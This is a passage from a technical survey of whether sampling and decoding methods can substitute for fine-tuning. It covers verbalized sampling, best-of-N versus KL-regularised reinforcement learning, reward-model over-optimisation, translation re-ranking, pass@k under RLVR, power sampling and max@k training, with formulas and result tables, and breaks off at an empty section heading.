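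If a user wants only one answer, generating five and discarding four takes about five times as many tokens. The program also has to pick the answer at random, because tuned models are poor at random selection. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the requested distribution. *Sample What You Say* (2026) therefore trains models to draw answers with the probabilities they state. It treats this as separate from restoring variety, since a varied set of answers can still have the wrong proportions.

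Prompting for more variety can also produce better training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions with each prompting method, then fine-tuned three small models on the results. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8% without this fine-tuning. Training on the uniform questions from direct requests lowered it to 30.6%, while questions from lists raised it to 34.3% and questions from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

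### Prompting and training on the same tasks

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues simulated people deciding how much to donate to a charity. GPT-4.1 prompted with verbalized sampling matched the human distribution of donations about as well as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on real conversations. But GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

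*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on the same models, which wrote school mathematics problems and commented on students' essays. The training data came from human authors. For DPO, the human text was the preferred answer and a model's text the rejected one. The table gives the average similarity in meaning between outputs, where lower is more varied. Before measuring similarity, the researchers replaced names, numbers and quotations with placeholders, so that a problem with new numbers wouldn't count as a new problem, and left out unacceptable answers.

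| Method | Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, Qwen-2.5-7B | Essays, Llama-3.1-8B | Essays, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.647 | 0.765 | 0.408 | 0.390 |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.587 | 0.594 | 0.397 | 0.406 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.567 | 0.645 | 0.392 | 0.278 |
| DPO | 0.567 | 0.608 | 0.417 | 0.367 |
| Human authors | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.257 | 0.257 |

With Llama, verbalized sampling and supervised fine-tuning scored within 0.02 of each other on both tasks. With Qwen, verbalized sampling did better on mathematics and fine-tuning did much better on essays. Training also reduced quality. Only 76% of Llama's mathematics problems were solvable after DPO, and only 75% of essay comments met the criteria for accuracy or relevance after supervised fine-tuning. Larger training sets might have helped, since these held about half of 1,477 problems and half of 3,021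 comments, fewer than the roughly 3,000 examples that Skobelev and colleagues needed for survey answers.

Stronger models were also much more uniform than people. Tan and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. When asked directly, the models wrote mathematics problems with 73% to 136% more overlap in wording than human-written ones, and essay comments with 45% to 98% more. Verbalized sampling lowered Gemini's similarity score on mathematics from 0.603 to 0.475, slightly below the human figure.

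The problems still covered a narrow range of tasks, however. Plain calculation made up 49% of the human-written problems and 81% of the models' problems after direct requests. Prompts for variety reduced the models' share to 64%, but problems that required students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations remained very rare. After training, calculation and construction tasks, such as drawing a graph, still made up 96% of the problems. In essay comments, the models included more questions after supervised fine-tuning, but relied on stock ones such as "Why is this relevant?"

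Developers can also change both the model and the prompt. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes restoring the pretrained weights in some layers of a tuned model. On open-ended questions, restored models from three families gave more varied answers than the fully tuned versions, even when both were prompted with verbalized sampling. The restored models' precision stayed high. The prompt brings out more of the answers a model can already give, and restoring the layers makes additional correct answers more likely.

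## Picking the best of many outputs versus training on the same reward

A developer can use a reward model, a scorer trained on human judgments, in training through reinforcement learning or at decoding through best-of-N, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. With a perfect scorer and a perfect optimiser, the two methods would improve quality by nearly the same amount for the same distance from the original model. Real scorers make errors, and both methods eventually lower true quality if they optimise too hard against the scorer. In machine translation, best-of-N raised the scorer's rating far more than reinforcement learning did, but each method did better on some of the other measures. Training a model on its own best-of-N outputs kept much of the benefit without drawing extra outputs at decoding.

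### How far best-of-N moves a model

Suppose that no two outputs have the same score and that no single output has much probability. Write u for the chance that a fresh draw from the reference model scores lower than output y. Output y wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. The probability of y under best-of-N is therefore

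p_N(y) = N · u^(N−1) · p(y).

With N = 16, the very best outputs become 16 times as likely as before, while a median output becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence from the reference model is the average of log(N · u^(N−1)) over the winning outputs. For a winner, log u averages −1/N, so the divergence is

log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula gives 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) explain in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the formula is in general an upper bound. Tied scores, for example, make the true distance smaller.

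The distance from the reference model grows only with the logarithm of N, so moving far from it takes many draws. A distance of 5 takes about 400 draws per output, and a distance of 10 takes about 60,000. Best-of-N also can't make any output more than N times as likely as it was, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have. If the reference model writes a certain reply once in 10,000 draws, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in 10,000.

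### When selection and training have the same target

As in the previous section, the optimum of KL-regularised training with reward r and penalty strength β is proportional to p(y) · e^(r/β). Since u^(N−1) equals e^((N−1) · log u), best-of-N is exactly this optimum for the reward log u, with β = 1/(N − 1). Unlike training on the raw scores, best-of-N uses only their order and ignores the size of the gaps between them.

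A variant called soft best-of-N does use the gaps between scores. It draws N outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the output's score. As β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-N. As N grows with β fixed, it approaches the optimum of KL-regularised training on the raw scores. Aminian and colleagues also cite a proof that ordinary best-of-N approaches this optimum if the scorer equals the true reward and certain other conditions hold.

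Picking the best of N outputs and training on the same reward give similar average rewards even at small N if rewards follow a normal distribution. For that case, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that no method at a KL divergence of K can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. The optimum of KL-regularised training reaches this limit. The table compares the limit with the average of the best of N normal draws.

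| N | KL divergence | Gain from best-of-N | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ |

Best-of-N gets more than 90% of the possible gain in each row. In this ideal case, the main reason to train is to avoid generating the extra outputs. In practice, training also stops short of its optimum, and scorers misjudge some outputs.

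### Early comparisons and over-optimisation

*WebGPT* (2021) compared the methods on a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned to answer questions using a web browser by imitating human demonstrations. Raters preferred the best of 64 of its answers, as scored by a reward model, to a single answer 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the same reward model helped only slightly, and adding it to best-of-N made little difference. The paper suggests several reasons. Best-of-N spends more computation on each question, and it lets the model visit many more websites and then judge the results with hindsight. Most of the reward model's training data came from the imitation model and from best-of-N, so it may have been less reliable on the answers that reinforcement learning produced. Reinforcement learning also needs more tuning than best-of-N, which has almost no settings to adjust.

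To measure what happens as either method pushes harder, researchers need far more judgments than people can affordably supply. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller scorers on those labels, and optimised against the smaller scorers. The gold score, which stood for true quality, rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold score with these formulas:

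best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the scorer. The first term is the improvement, and the second is the damage from exploiting the scorer's errors. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the gain would peak at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 draws. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after tests with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data.

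Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model for the same gain. Many changes to a model increase the KL divergence without affecting the reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two methods. At equal scores from the small scorer, reinforcement learning started with a lower gold score but reached a higher peak. This is the reverse of the WebGPT result, although another reward model judged the outputs here. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn this may depend on their settings.

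Overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

Larger scorers and more training data both helped in the 2022 experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly as

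√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. The law fitted both best-of-N and an idealised version of KL-regularised training. Once K passes roughly log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit very slowly. Doubling the gain requires four times the logarithm, so a developer who had reached the limit with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. Switching from selection to training doesn't avoid this limit, because their proof covers any method that learns the reward from those comparisons.

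### Why win rate and average reward give opposite verdicts

Theorists have disagreed about whether best-of-N makes good use of an imperfect scorer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) judge a method by the average true reward of its outputs, and a scorer by its average squared error on the reference model's outputs. They prove that, by these measures, best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical value, and that even with the best N it can do worse than other sampling methods. In one of their GSM8K experiments, accuracy rose with N and then fell. Their alternative draws many outputs but limits how strongly it favours improbable ones, so the quality of its outputs doesn't fall as N grows.

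A year later, Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached the opposite verdict. They judge a method by its win rate, the chance that its output is truly better than a single draw from the reference model. They judge a scorer by ε, the rate at which it puts two such draws in the wrong order. The shortfall of best-of-N against an ideal policy is then at most about

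N · ε · log(1/ε) + (a term that shrinks as N grows).

Picking the best of N outputs can lose quality because the scorer makes errors or because N draws are too few to find the good outputs. A proof shows that when N balances these two losses, no other method that only samples and scores can improve on the guaranteed result by more than a logarithmic factor.

An invented example shows how best-of-n sampling can beat a single draw most of the time yet have a lower average reward. Suppose the true rewards of ordinary replies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reply in 10,000 has a hidden fault that makes its true reward −100, but the scorer rates it above everything else and ranks all other replies correctly. A single draw has an average reward of 0.49. Best-of-100 returns a faulty reply about 1% of the time, which lowers its average reward to just below zero, but it still beats a single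 draw 98% of the time. Its win rate stays high because a faulty reply counts as only one loss, however low its reward.

A large N makes results worse by either measure. With 10,000 draws, best-of-N returns a faulty reply 63% of the time, and its win rate falls to about 37%. Sriraman and Block propose returning a random output from the top-scoring fraction instead of the single best. Choosing at random from the top 100 draws would bring the risk of a faulty reply back to about 1%. They also prove that Huang and colleagues' method can have a much lower win rate than theirs.

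Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is usually the more natural measure, because reward models learn from pairwise comparisons and the size of a reward means little by itself. That is reasonable for the style or helpfulness of chat replies. Win rate is less suitable where a rare failure could do serious harm, because it counts a loss the same whether the output is disastrous or slightly clumsy. When every output is either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and well-tuned best-of-N is optimal on both.

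Neither analysis includes reinforcement learning. A model trained on the same scorer would also learn to favour the faulty reply, and because training does not cap the increase in that reply's probability at a factor of N, the model could come to write little else. Soft best-of-N offers some protection at decoding, and Aminian and colleagues found that it reduced over-optimisation most when the scorer was poor.

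### Translation with the same scorer

Machine translation allows a direct test because researchers already have scorers trained on human ratings. COMET compares a translation with a human reference, while COMET-QE needs only the source sentence. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, used such scorers to filter the training data, to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, and to choose among 100 candidate translations at decoding. They also tried minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which picks the candidate most similar on average to the others, as measured by a metric such as COMET.

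The table gives results for English to German on a large public dataset. BLEU here measures overlap with a human translation. BLEURT is another learned metric, and none of these systems optimised for it.

| Method | COMET-QE | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training data | 39.5 | 84.4 | 74.7 | 35.0 |
| Filtered data | 42.0 | 85.5 | 75.9 | 35.5 |
| Filtered, then reinforcement learning on COMET-QE | 44.7 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 36.0 |
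| Filtered, then re-ranking by COMET-QE | 53.8 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| Filtered, then both | 53.2 | 87.3 | 76.3 | 32.7 |
| Filtered, then MBR decoding with COMET | 47.9 | 88.0 | 76.5 | 33.6 |

Re-ranking raised the COMET-QE score by 11.8 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 2.7, so training missed most of the available gain. One possible reason is that the model generated its training translations by beam search, which explores few alternatives. The smaller gain may also have protected translation quality, because reinforcement learning improved BLEU slightly while re-ranking lowered it by four points. BLEU can penalise a good translation for using different words from the reference, so this drop alone doesn't prove that re-ranking exploited the scorer's errors. The French results are more worrying because re-ranking by COMET-QE also lowered BLEURT, from 68.1 to 66.2.

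Ramos and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is better than re-ranking, but their results support this only on some metrics. When both methods used COMET, reinforcement learning scored higher on BLEU on all four datasets, while MBR decoding scored higher on BLEURT on all four. The comparison doesn't clearly show which method is better, because BLEURT and COMET were trained on similar human ratings and may share some errors, and no human compared the translations.

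Filtering the training data often helped more than reinforcement learning. For English to French, filtering raised BLEU from 31.5 to 35.6, and reinforcement learning on COMET-QE then added only 0.6. Without filtering, the same kind of reinforcement learning lowered BLEU for English to German from 35.0 to 34.2.

The difference in computing time is easier to establish. On one graphics processor, reinforcement learning for English to German took 288 minutes. The trained model then translated the 2,999 test sentences in 5 minutes, while re-ranking took 183 minutes. Training therefore used less time overall after about 4,900 sentences. For the other three datasets, that point came between 5,700 and 7,700 sentences, which a busy translation service would reach very quickly.

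### Training a model on its own re-ranked outputs

Developers can also use selection during training by drawing many outputs for each prompt, keeping the best, and fine-tuning the model on those with ordinary likelihood training. This avoids the instability of reinforcement learning. According to Aminian and colleagues, Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-N outputs.

In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) tested this on a small English-to-German model. They drew 256 candidates per sentence and chose one with MetricX-XXL-QE, a scorer that needs no reference translation. The fine-tuned models then used plain beam search. Comet20, a version of COMET, was not used in the selection, but MetricX-XXL is closely related to the scorer. Nine professional translators marked errors for the last column, so lower is better.

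| Model | MetricX-XXL | Comet20 | Human error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, beam search | 80.5 | 57.8 | 1.42 |
| Original, re-ranked | 82.9 | 59.2 | 1.29 |
| Fine-tuned on 30,000 re-ranked outputs | 81.3 | 59.6 | – |
| Fine-tuned on 200,000 re-ranked outputs | 81.4 | 60.5 | – |
| Fine-tuned on 30,000 human translations | 81.5 | 61.0 | 1.18 |
| The same, then on 200,000 re-ranked outputs | 81.6 | 61.1 | 1.10 |

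The models trained only on re-ranked outputs recovered about a third of the gain on MetricX-XXL, yet they beat the re-ranked original on Comet20. One plausible explanation is that some of the original's gain came from exploiting errors in the scorer. Such errors vary from sentence to sentence, which makes them harder for a model to learn than consistent improvements. Results with PaLM-2, a larger Google model, fit this explanation. Re-ranking lowered PaLM-2's own Comet20 score from 63.2 to 60.9, but small models trained on its re-ranked translations scored 62.3.

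The human ratings don't settle whether training on re-ranked outputs works better than re-ranking itself. The fine-tuned model that clearly beat re-ranking was also trained on human translations, and the translators who gave the ratings didn't evaluate the models trained only on re-ranked outputs.

The improvement came from selection, not from the extra training. When Finkelstein and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on its own beam-search translations, its Comet20 score fell to 57.1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, recommends that language model developers run a similar check by also training on randomly chosen outputs. It adds that drawing more outputs helps only if the reward model can score good answers above bad ones.

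Preparing a training example takes about as much compute as serving one re-ranked output. Fine-tuning on 30,000 re-ranked sentences therefore saves compute after roughly 30,000 translations, plus however many it takes to offset the fine-tuning itself. A developer can reduce the compute needed by drawing fewer candidates, since 256 per sentence gave no better a model than 32. The selection method makes a bigger difference. Scoring the candidates for one sentence took about 4 seconds of processor time with MetricX-XXL-QE and nearly 8 minutes, on a faster processor, with MBR decoding, which compares every candidate with every other. Few services could run MBR decoding for each request, but a developer can run it once for a training set.

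The fine-tuned model gains less from further selection. A second round of the procedure lowered Comet20 from 59.6 to 58.1 and returned MetricX-XXL to about its original level. Using the same selection method again at decoding can also lower the score. A model trained on the results of MBR decoding scored 58.0 with beam search, 55.2 with MBR decoding and 60.0 with re-ranking by the other scorer. A developer who selects outputs both in training and at decoding should therefore use a different scorer for each. Fine-tuning also locks in the choice of scorer, whereas a developer who re-ranks at decoding can replace a faulty scorer the same day.

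### Pricing reinforcement learning in samples

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measures how many images from an untuned image generator match one image from a version trained by reinforcement learning. The study used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 398 new prompts and a reward that a program can check, such as whether the requested objects appear. With a perfect picker, which always finds a correct image if there is one, 7.5 images from the untuned model matched one from the trained version.

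Practical pickers did worse. When an image had to pass two automatic judges, a vision-language model choosing among 16 images scored 9.3 percentage points below a single image from the trained model. Human judges put the gap at 5.5 and 6.5 points in two separate checks. A judge that resembled the training reward exaggerated the trained model's lead, and the lead disappeared with a judge that resembled the picker. The translation results rest largely on related metrics, so they could have similar biases.

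The advantage of training also differed greatly between prompts, which the average doesn't show. When the prompt didn't specify a position, a person looking through about three images from the untuned model found a correct one as often as the trained model produced one in a single attempt. When the prompt did specify a position, as in "a green laptop left of a pink pizza", eight images from the untuned model included a correct one for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. Selection can't help much when the model almost never produces a good candidate. Of 20 prompts that only the trained model solved within 128 attempts, the untuned model solved half when Bhatnagar allowed it 1,024.

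Best-of-16 used 16.4 times as much processor time per prompt as generating one image from the trained model. Training took about 2,000 processor-hours, so the trained model would need to handle about 267,000 prompts to save that much time.

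## Reinforcement learning for reasoning versus better sampling from the untrained model

When a program can check answers, as in mathematics and programming, a developer can use it to train the model, or sample many answers and keep one that passes. Reinforcement learning makes a single answer much more likely to be correct. But when each model gets dozens or hundreds of attempts per question, the base model, which has only been pretrained, often solves as many problems as the trained one, or more. Newer training rules avoid most of this disadvantage. Power sampling, a decoding method that requires no further training, fell well short of reinforcement learning on harder problems, although it initially seemed to match it.

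### Where the base model catches up

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, draws a group of answers to each problem, often eight. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each wrong answer is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It is therefore unclear whether this training can add new solutions or only makes the model's existing ones more frequent.

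In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks. The models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each model gave up to 1,024 answers per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any answer was correct. The trained models solved more problems with one answer each, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 answers per problem. The pattern was the same for programming and for mathematics with diagrams.

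A base model could get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. A base model also solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had solved too. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap.

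The size of the loss depends on how long training lasts. The table gives their results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B. The model was trained on part of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and tested on the rest and on MATH-500.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
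| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the model had made most of its gain in pass@1 and lost almost nothing in pass@256. Three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test. Most of the drop in pass@256 came later, when further training added little accuracy.

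*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a team that cancelled a planned longer run after a result of this kind. The base model had solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and the trained model had solved 19. The report notes that there are stronger claims of new abilities for ProRL, a different recipe that trains for longer on more varied tasks and periodically resets the reference model, but the team did not test those claims.

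### Whether different training can add solutions

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion strictly, as the trained model solving a problem that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts. Almost nothing could meet this definition if it were taken literally, because softmax gives every text some probability. Researchers therefore limit the number of attempts, often to 256. A problem that the base model solves on average once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of remaining unsolved after 256, so a few apparent gains may be luck.

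Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain the decline at large k with a short calculation. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The benefit of a small increase in p is the derivative,

k(1 − p)^(k−1).

At p = 1/8 and k = 256, this is less than a trillionth. Once one answer in eight is correct, more training on that problem can't noticeably improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved. When they trained only on problems where none of eight sampled answers was correct, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks.

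The proposed method weights each problem by the expected benefit, allowing for uncertainty about p. With the paper's settings, a problem with no correct answers gets a weight of 6, a problem with one gets 2.1, and a problem with four or more is dropped from the update. Wrong answers have a reward of −1, and the method doesn't cancel this reward when the whole group fails, so the model still learns to avoid the wrong answers it sampled. The table compares this method with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

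| Test and model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500, weighted problems | 75.6 | 86.3 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025, base | 7.4 | 16.0 | 26.4 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025, weighted problems | 9.9 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 63.3 |

The base model overtook GRPO between 4 and 8 attempts on MATH-500 and between 8 and 16 on AIME, while the new method stayed ahead of the base model throughout. But its ten-point lead on AIME at 256 attempts is a difference of three problems, and on two larger benchmarks its pass@256 was within 0.2 points of the base model's. The experiment is strong evidence that training can avoid losing solutions the base model could already find, but weaker evidence that it adds many new ones.

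Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, reached a similar result with a different method. Rare correct solutions can disappear during training before the model samples them often enough for training to reinforce them. Zhou kept the trained model close to the base model on problems where this was likely and trained normally on the others, which improved both pass@1 and coverage over GRPO.

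The largest average gain came in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which trained five models in three rounds. Each round began with a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems that the model being trained could barely solve or couldn't solve, and continued with GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions extends coverage, so the teacher's solutions probably account for part of the gain.

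### Power sampling

If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely solutions more likely, a decoder might do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed drawing each complete text y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is its probability under the base model. With α set to 4, as in the paper, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This power distribution is equivalent to a sequence-level temperature of 1/4.

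To compare it with a token-level temperature of 1/4, suppose a solution begins with step A (probability 0.4) or step B (probability 0.6). A has one continuation, and B has three equally likely ones.

| Text | Original | Token temperature 1/4 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its continuation | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| B and each of its three continuations | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

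A low temperature favours B, the likelier first step, while the power distribution favours A, which leads to the likeliest complete text. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete text to the fourth power before adding them up, so A gets a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and B, which leads to three texts, gets 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048. Sampling from the power distribution can help in a proof where a tempting step leads to several weak arguments.

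Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, since it would require the probability of every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two texts. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. Then it accepts or rejects the rewrite, repeats this ten times and moves on to the next block. If the rewrites came from the unmodified model, the program would accept any rewrite at least as probable as the old text, and a less probable one with chance

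(p(new) / p(old))^(α−1).

With α = 4, it would accept a rewrite half as probable as the old text one time in eight. Karan and Du actually draw the rewrites at a token temperature of 1/4, and the full formula corrects for that.

The program generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rewrites per block, T is the length of the text in tokens and B is the number of tokens per block. For the average MATH-500 answer of 679 tokens, this multiplier is 8.84. It grows in proportion to length, so it would be about 88 for an answer ten times as long.

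The table gives single-answer accuracy in percent. HumanEval consists of short programming problems and GPQA of graduate-level science questions. GRPO trained only on mathematics.

| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
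| Phi-3.5-mini, base | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH-500 with the Qwen model and beat it on programming. But lowering the temperature produced about three-quarters of the MATH-500 gain with no extra computation. Power sampling's large lead on HumanEval with Phi is little evidence about training in general, because that GRPO run barely improved mathematics and made the model worse at programming than the base model. The result was clearer for diversity, where power sampling with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 beat GRPO at every k above 1 and ended level with the base model at large k.

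### Cheaper versions and harder tests

Later methods are more efficient. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with estimates from sampled continuations and cuts the waiting time more than tenfold. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates many texts in parallel and matched or beat the original method on 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites only near positions where the model is uncertain.

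Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these programs don't reach the power distribution and mostly select probable texts. On MATH-500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, Power-SMC scored 70.6%. A simple program that regularly kept and copied the most probable partial answers scored 70.0%, and low-temperature sampling scored 63.1%.

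KL-regularised training can also target the power distribution, which is exactly its optimum when the reward is β(α − 1) · log p(y). An instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 78.4% on MATH-500 with this training and 76.9% with Power-SMC, while Phi scored 43.6% with training and 46.6% with Power-SMC. The trained Qwen base model collapsed into very short answers, because a short text has fewer probabilities to multiply and is therefore more probable. The decoders avoided this collapse only because they did not reach the power distribution.

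*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the original power sampler on three base models. On MATH-500, it scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6, which partly explains why the gain was smaller than Karan and Du's. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain and trailed the trained models by about 6 to 14 points. It also raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

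A majority vote is another way to use the extra tokens when answers are easy to compare. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), a vote among 32 ordinary answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 92.0% on MATH-500, compared with 76.2% for power sampling. Combining the two may not help, because less varied samples can agree on the same wrong answer (*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, 2026).

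### Training for the best of k answers

A developer who knows that users will draw k answers and keep the best can train for exactly that. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, maximise max@k, the average of the highest reward among k answers:

E[max(r(y₁), …, r(y_k))].

When rewards are either 0 or 1, this is pass@k. They worked on programming and rewarded each program by the share of tests it passed, because rewarding only complete success had made their model worse.

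The method changes only the reward, and the training update still multiplies each answer's reward by the gradient of its log-probability. From n sampled answers, the method forms every possible group of k. An answer's new reward is the sum of the best score from each group that contains it, divided by the total number of groups. The table shows an example with n = 4 and k = 2, which gives six groups. As in GRPO, the advantages are the rewards minus their average, divided by their standard deviation.

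| Tests passed | Ordinary advantage | New reward | max@2 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.13 | 0.28 | −0.75 |
| 20% | −0.60 | 0.28 | −0.75 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| 100% | 1.53 | 0.50 | 1.69 |

Ordinary training reinforces the program that passes half the tests because its score is above average. Under max@2, that program's advantage is negative, since a better program would usually replace it. The worst two programs count equally, so training does less to favor a safe, mediocre attempt over a risky one. Bagirov and colleagues also derive an approximate correction for answers sampled from a slightly older version of the model, since training software commonly reuses such answers.

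A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for programming on 2,490 CodeContests problems. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed by one answer and by the best of 128 answers. LiveCodeBench is a separate set of programming problems.

| Training | CodeContests, one | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 71.0 | 26.6 | 59.8 |
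| Ordinary, one pass | 40.1 | 70.1 | 34.3 | 60.8 |
| Ordinary, four passes | 40.4 | 70.3 | 34.7 | 62.7 |
| max@k, one pass | 37.0 | 71.8 | 33.8 | 61.6 |

After one pass over the data, max@k training scored 1.7 and 0.8 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning when 128 answers were available, but 3.1 and 0.5 points lower on a single answer. Four passes of ordinary reinforcement learning did even better on LiveCodeBench. The advantage of max@k training over ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore small, and the reported gain of up to 3.7 points is over other methods that train for repeated sampling.

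### One answer, many answers and equal compute

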